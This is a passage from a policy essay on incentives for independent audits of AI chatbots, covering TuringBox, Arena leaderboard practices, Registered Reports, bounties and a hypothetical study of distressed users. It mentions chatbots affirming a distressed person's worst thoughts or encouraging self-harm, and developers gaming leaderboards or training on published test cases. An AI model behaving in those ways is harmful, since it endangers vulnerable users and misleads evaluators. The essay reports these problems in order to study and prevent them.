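Customers could give companies a reason to seek evaluation even without a law. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits, with especially strict ones for health and defence. A public hospital system has more bargaining power than a single patient, and a company that wants its contract can't simply ignore its conditions. But a purchasing rule can lead to a private report as easily as a public one. The hospital system might use a bad result to negotiate a lower price and never tell other hospitals.

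Insurance could work more slowly. If a hospital's ordinary liability policy also covers a chatbot's mistakes, the hospital may pay the same premium whether its chatbot is safe or dangerous. If insurers exclude those mistakes, the hospital has to pay for injuries itself or buy separate cover, and the seller will want to know how often the chatbot fails. Brundage and colleagues want a quick decision on such exclusions. They also want governments to require the leading AI companies they buy from to have explicit cover for AI risks. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a stake in this market.

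AI insurers might share the cost of testing a popular chatbot, as fire insurers did for electrical goods when they backed UL. But an insurer that pays for its own tests may prefer to keep the results private, since they help it set better prices than its competitors. It is hard to find public evidence that AI insurers or government buyers have led companies to seek published studies.

Certification has had more uptake, but buyers can learn little from this kind of certificate about how a system behaves. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it had received a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate can show that a company has procedures for identifying risks and assigning responsibility for them. It doesn't include an error rate, and a company with excellent procedures can still sell a chatbot that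 fails to recognise emergencies. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting the auditors instead, with specialist qualifications and penalties for poor work.

California's list of designated IVOs could eventually give public buyers a simple contract condition. A hospital system could ask for a designated IVO to evaluate the version it plans to use, and require the company to let the IVO publish the failure rate, whatever it is. The company could still protect its source code and training methods, because a hospital doesn't need either to compare how two chatbots perform in emergencies.

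## Which new rewards would lead researchers to do this work?

A hospital system can insist on an evaluator's right to publish, but it still needs researchers who want to do the evaluation. Many qualified researchers will advance their careers faster by building a new chatbot. In their 2018 paper describing the AI knowledge gap, Epstein and colleagues proposed a remedy called TuringBox.

### A market without money

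TuringBox was a proposed website where contributors would upload AI systems, or scripts that sent requests to a company's API. Examiners, many of them social scientists, would choose systems to test. Epstein and colleagues wrote that both groups would act on incentives "rather than money".

TuringBox could have saved examiners months of programming. Alan Mislove's group at Northeastern University, which studied algorithms, often spent months writing code before it could gather any data, according to The Economist's *To understand digital advertising, study its algorithms* (2018). On TuringBox, an examiner would pick several systems from a menu, supply a dataset and read the results, without any programming. *TuringBox* (Epstein, Payne and colleagues, 2018) describes two planned demonstrations. In one, users would check whether commercial image-recognition services treated people differently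 according to body type. In the other, they would swap words such as "white" and "black" throughout a large collection of text and see whether programs that rate a text's mood gave different scores.

Contributors would get an automatic comparison of their system with others, plus reputation points based on how well their system performed on accuracy, fairness, and any other measure the examiners chose. Examiners would earn points for the quality of their studies, as judged by other examiners and by the contributors.

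These rules were flawed because contributors would earn fewer points for connecting worse products to TuringBox, although examiners most needed access to those products. For example, a volunteer whose script connected a face-analysis service that misclassified a third of darker-skinned women would earn fewer points than someone who connected a better product. Contributors would also help rate studies that made their own systems look bad.

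Epstein and colleagues thought companies might join to show that their products were free of bias. But a company that expected a bad result had no reason to upload anything. Staying silent would have put it under the pressure Grossman described only if customers had noticed that its product was missing, and few had heard of TuringBox. Iyad Rahwan, who led the project, told The Economist that many companies in digital advertising were reluctant to upload their algorithms, so he would begin with less sensitive systems, such as open-source language-processing programs.

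Rahwan planned to finish the software by summer 2018, publish the code and hand the platform to a non-profit. The team wrote on the TuringBox website that it was "not yet a functional site" and that the full version was coming soon. There is no known record of a launch. TuringBox is now among MIT Media Lab's archived projects, and the lab lists Rahwan, Epstein and several others on the team as past members.

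Nobody seems to have explained publicly why TuringBox stopped. One likely reason is that the team faced the incentives it was trying to change. A conference demonstration and an article in Nature help an academic career, but maintaining a website for other people's research does little for it. Epstein and colleagues hoped TuringBox would do for AI what Amazon's Mechanical Turk had done for experiments on people, but Mechanical Turk pays its participants.

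### Why companies went to Arena

Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena, did attract the companies. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that takes account of how strong each opponent was. On the usual version of this scale, a model with a lead of d points should win a share of contests equal to

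1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

The platform's operator, then named LMArena, counted more than 400 public models and more than 300 tests of unreleased ones in *Celebrating Community Impact*. Companies participate partly for the publicity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their rankings when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Companies also receive conversations they can use to improve their models, and they can enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label, see its score privately and decide what to release.

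In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised these private tests. They examined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models. In tests run between January and March 2025, they found 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from universities. A company that tests 27 versions can release the one with the highest score and never mention the others.

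Picking the highest score exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

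The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues describe a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points from testing 20. The two figures can't come from the same simulation, because more attempts should raise the best score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank to nothing as new users voted.

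If scores vary by luck along a bell curve, the best of 10 will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 27 about 2.0 and the best of 50 about 2.25. The two identical models had margins of error of about 20 points either way, so the standard deviation was roughly 10 points if these are the usual 95% ranges. Luck would then add about 15 points to the best of 10 identical versions and 20 points to the best of 27. LMArena's 11 points imply a standard deviation of about 5, which is reasonable if each version gets more votes. A gain of 100 points would require versions that differed in real quality, in which case the company would also have found a better model. By this rough calculation, luck alone probably adds 10 or 20 points, which can still lift a model past several competitors.

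The two sides also disagreed less than it seemed about the share of open models. LMArena complained that the researchers put open models at 8.8% of the activity, when its own figure was 40.9%. In the paper, fully open-source models account for 8.9% of the data, and models that anyone can download but that are not fully open account for another 29.7%. The total of 38.6% is close to LMArena's figure.

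Several of the critics, including the first authors, work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and the paper discloses this. LMArena answered that every company could test several versions and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The defence is fair but limited, because a university with one model gains nothing from being allowed to test 27.

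Arena's policy as of 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows companies to test several unreleased versions and withdraw them. If a company later releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But once a test of a public model starts, Arena won't stop it and publishes the score whatever the result. For a product already on sale, this is close to what TuringBox's designers wanted.

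A company can still enter a model that differs from its ordinary product. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Companies that want an early score on the public leaderboard must now confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they will release.

Arena also earns a growing amount of money from the companies it ranks. The Next Web reported that by June 2026, Arena's annualised revenue from selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses had reached $100 million. This resembles the company-pays model, although the public rankings are based on votes that no single customer controls.

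Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. This would stop companies from picking the luckiest result, but it would also remove much of their reason to submit unreleased models, just as a disclosure law can discourage testing. Researchers who study products already on sale can avoid this dilemma because they don't need the company to take part. Arena also scores models by which answers visitors like, which suits the companies, but a distressed person may like an answer that agrees with her worst thoughts. Researchers who want to measure this behaviour in models will have to get their rewards from journals, funders and universities.

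### Accepting a study before anyone knows the results

A journal can offer credit before anyone knows whether the findings are exciting. Under a format called Registered Reports, researchers submit their question and method before they collect data, and reviewers criticise the plan while the researchers can still change it. If the journal approves the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the outcome, provided the researchers follow it.

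*The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) explains that reviewers look at the paper again when it is finished, to check whether the researchers followed the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Reviewers cannot reopen the argument about the method, and the editor cannot reject the paper because of its results. The Center for Open Science quotes Chambers, who has long promoted the format, as saying that authors' incentives change "from producing the most beautiful story to the most accurate one".

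The best-known comparison comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that the Registered Report format reduced selective publication, false positives or both.

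Nobody assigned the papers to the two formats at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Psychologists may choose Registered Reports to test an idea they doubt or repeat an experiment they distrust, and such studies would produce fewer positive results in any journal. But the 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. Well-designed studies might have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so they would have supported only about 80% of the hypotheses in the ordinary papers even if every one had been true.

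This format would help most with null results, like the one on race and gender in the ChatGPT Health test. A journal that had approved the plan would have had to publish that result even if it had been the paper's only finding.

The main weakness is that reviewers may need months to approve a plan, and the product may change before they finish. A plan for studying a chatbot should therefore specify a rule for choosing which version to test, such as whatever the free service offers on the first Monday of each quarter. A published plan could also show the company the test questions in advance. The researchers could prevent this by giving the questions to the journal under seal and publishing them when the study ends.

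### Conference tracks for audits and replications

A conference track offers more familiar credit, because hiring committees already know the leading conferences. NeurIPS accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* in 2025, so researchers can publish there by criticising something already in use. However, that paper examined how the field ranks its models, which obviously interests other machine-learning researchers. An audit of one company's medical chatbot is harder to fit into the existing evaluation categories.

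A track for product audits could ask reviewers to judge whether the measurement was sound and whether the product's users needed the result. A paper wouldn't have to teach engineers anything about models in general. The track could also accept two-page replications that run an earlier test, such as the one of ChatGPT Health, on a new version of the product.

Such a track may not help researchers' careers if committees see it as a place for weaker papers. Organisers can reduce that risk by publishing audits in the main proceedings and reviewing them as strictly as other work. They can't do much about the annual deadline, which is one reason to combine a track with a journal that accepts papers throughout the year.

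### Paying for faults and making them citable

In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, offered cash to people who found flaws in its language model OLMo. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 hackers took part. To win money, a participant had to show that the institute needed to tell the public more about the model's purpose, abilities or dangers. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged the submissions.

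Under this rule, a shocking answer is not enough. If the documentation already disclosed that OLMo invents medical facts, another invented medical fact would presumably earn nothing. The event also shows that a bounty can recruit hundreds of testers for one model, many more than a university team could hire. It is weaker evidence about whether such testing can be independent, because the institute judged complaints about its own product and employed more than half of the paper's authors. A commercial developer with more to lose might reject embarrassing findings, or pay for them on condition that the tester keep quiet.

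An outside panel could decide the awards instead, and the rules could let a participant publish even if she didn't win. Bounties would also have to cover more kinds of flaws. Longpre and Appel write that developers who include AI in their bounties often limit them to security flaws. A tester who shows that a chatbot encourages a depressed person to stop seeing friends may therefore receive no bounty.

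Longpre and Appel also want developers to accept anonymous reports and let the tester stay in contact while the company reproduces the fault. Anonymity protects testers who fear a lawsuit, but it won't help them get a job. For researchers who want credit, a registry could publish the standard flaw report under their names, with a permanent identifier that other papers can cite. Software security already has a similar system, in which publicly known vulnerabilities get identification numbers used across the field.

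A citable report would let a researcher claim a finding within days, long before a journal could publish it. But a committee may count reports without reading them, so a researcher could describe one fault in ten slightly different reports and appear to have done ten pieces of work.

### Would these rewards produce trivial or exaggerated faults?

Some researchers would do this work for a reward, especially if a bounty paid for each bad answer they found. But suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply once in every 1,000 attempts. Someone who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. Her screenshot would be real, but it would reflect how many times she tried more than the danger to an ordinary user.

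Academic papers can exaggerate in a similar way. If a team compares 20 unrelated chatbot behaviours between two groups of users, and the chatbot actually treats both groups identically, there is still a 64% chance that at least one difference will pass the usual 5% test for significance. The team could then write a paper about that behaviour and leave out the other 19.

Several of the proposals can reduce these problems if their organizers set the right conditions. Researchers who submit a Registered Report must name their main outcome in advance, so they can't choose the most alarming of 20 afterwards. Bounty programs can require researchers to report a failure rate, as the proposed flaw report does, and withhold part of the payment until a second person reproduces the result. Funders can pay for completed studies rather than for faults found, so that a researcher who finds nothing wrong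 earns as much as one who finds a serious fault.

Judging whether a finding is trivial is harder because people disagree about what matters. Organisers could publish a severity scale before testing begins, with a reply that encourages self-harm at the top and a rude one near the bottom. They would still have to argue about the cases in between. Conference rules also cannot stop journalists from preferring dramatic findings.

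This is a good objection to paying carelessly, but current rewards also encourage exaggeration. A company that tests 27 versions of a model and advertises the best score is selecting its evidence as much as a critic who keeps one screenshot out of 3,000. The same conditions would improve both the company's reporting and the critic's.

### Grants, permanent staff and old versions

Researchers need money as well as credit, because they have to pay clinicians and programmers. Arena itself now funds outside research on AI evaluation, under terms set out in *Supporting Independent Research in AI Evaluation*. Tenure-track professors at American universities can apply for up to $50,000 per project, and they conduct the work independently by default. Arena says it typically answers within eight weeks, which is fast enough for a study of a product that changes often. But students, temporary researchers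 and anyone outside the United States can't apply, and $50,000 won't cover a salary for long.

Short grants suit a single project, such as the Volkswagen study, better than repeated tests. A five-year grant could support the same team through many versions of a product. It would also let a university hire permanent staff to maintain the testing software. Mislove's students might not have needed months to build new tools if an engineer had kept the old ones working.

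A team with a long grant may go on receiving money after its questions are out of date. Funders could review the work halfway through and judge it by whether the tests were sound and the results public. If they judged it by the number of faults found, they would bring back the problem with bounties.

Researchers also need access to the systems. TuringBox would have run uploaded programs on its own servers, so a sociologist wouldn't have needed to install anything. A shared computing centre could do this today for models that anyone can download, which are often too large for a department's machines, but it couldn't run ChatGPT unless OpenAI gave it the model.

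For closed products, keeping old versions available would be more useful. Arena removes a model from its leaderboard if the company doesn't keep it accessible for at least 30 days after launch. Companies accept this condition because they want the ranking, so a journal, a large customer or a government might get them to agree to a longer period. Thirty days is enough to collect votes but far too short to repeat a published study. An archive for that purpose would have to last at least two years and include the instructions and filters as well as the model.

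Companies could reasonably object that running an old model costs money, and that a version they withdrew because it was dangerous shouldn't remain open to everyone. A secure archive for approved researchers would address the second objection. Researchers would still have to test the current product, because even a complete archive would show only how earlier versions behaved.

### Hiring rules

All the academic rewards depend on how departments judge job applicants. A department could state in writing that it counts product audits, replications, published flaw reports and well-maintained test sets, and that it will ask experts in evaluation to judge them. Candidates would then know this while they were still choosing what to study, years before the hiring decision.

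The evidence for such rules is indirect. The improved reporting of NIH-funded medical trials suggests that academics are more likely to fulfill a duty when an institution they depend on considers it in making decisions, but it doesn't show that a hiring rule would lead more of them to audit chatbots.

One department also can't change the job market alone. A young researcher may apply to 30 universities, and professors at other universities will write the letters that decide her tenure. If only her own department values audits, she takes a risk by doing them. Funders could ask every university they fund to adopt the rule, though committees could formally agree and continue to count citations.

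### What each proposal would fix

The table includes safe harbours because none of the academic rewards protects a researcher from a company.

| Proposal | Credit | Money | Access | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A market like TuringBox | Partly, through points | No | Yes, to uploaded systems | No |
| Acceptance before results | Yes | No | No | No |
| Conference tracks | Yes | No | No | No |
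| Bounties for behavioural flaws | No | Partly, for successful testers | No | Only if the rules include a safe harbour |
| Citable flaw reports | Partly | No | No | No |
| Long-term grants and staff posts | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Shared computing and archived versions | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Hiring rules | Yes | No | No | No |
| Safe harbour | No | No | Partly, by keeping accounts open | Yes |

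### A two-year study of distressed users

A hypothetical assistant professor of computer science faces a tenure decision in three years. She wants to know how a popular chatbot responds to people in distress and whether updates make its responses better or worse. Clinicians help her write 40 fictional users. One is a lonely man who wants the chatbot to agree that his friends hate him. Another is a student who mentions a plan for self-harm only in her sixth message.

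Every three months for two years, she runs each conversation ten times because the chatbot's answers vary. That makes 400 conversations per round and 3,200 in total. Her main measure is the share of conversations in which the chatbot encourages harm, agrees with a dangerous belief or fails to suggest help when clinical guidelines call for it.

Grading the conversations costs far more than the chatbot subscription. If a clinician needs five minutes for each conversation and a second clinician checks a random fifth of them, grading takes 320 hours and costs $32,000 at $100 an hour. A grant of $50,000 would leave $18,000, far too little to pay a programmer for two years. Testing every month instead of every quarter would raise the grading cost to $96,000. The researcher therefore needs a grant that covers both years and includes a staff post.

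The researcher also needs a safe harbour before she sends the first message, because her self-harm test cases could get her accounts suspended. But if she gives the company a list of those accounts, it could treat them differently from everyone else's. Her university could instead hold the list and vouch for her only if the company suspended an account. If the product can alert relatives or emergency services, she would need a quick way to call off a false alarm.

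Without special arrangements, she might also have nothing to show until the third year, just before the tenure decision. A journal that accepted her plan in the first six months would give her something to put on her CV early, and she could be sure of publishing even if the chatbot behaved well. If she found a dangerous fault along the way, she could publish a citable report after giving the company time to fix it. Her department would have to promise in writing, before she started, that the accepted plan and the reports would count toward tenure.

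The company could train the chatbot on the conversations in her early reports, so she should keep ten of the 40 cases secret until the end. If the chatbot improved only on the published cases, the company had probably trained it to pass them without fixing the behaviour they were meant to test.

She could manage without some of the other proposals. Shared computing wouldn't help, because the chatbot runs on the company's servers. A bounty might do harm if it required secrecy. An archive of old versions would let other teams check her work, but she can protect her own comparison more easily by saving every conversation. At the end, the clinicians could regrade a mix of old and new conversations without seeing the dates, to show whether their standards had changed.

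The smallest workable combination is therefore a safe harbour, a two-year grant with a staff post, a journal's acceptance in advance and the department's written promise. A tenured professor could do without the promise and perhaps the early acceptance, but she would need the grant and the safe harbour just as much. If the company refused a safe harbour, either researcher could test a model that anyone can download, but the chatbot that most distressed people use would remain unstudied.

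Even the full study would use invented people. To find out whether real users felt better or sought help, she would need approval from an ethics committee and volunteers willing to share their conversations and answer questions for months afterwards. That would be a reasonable next project for a researcher who already has tenure.
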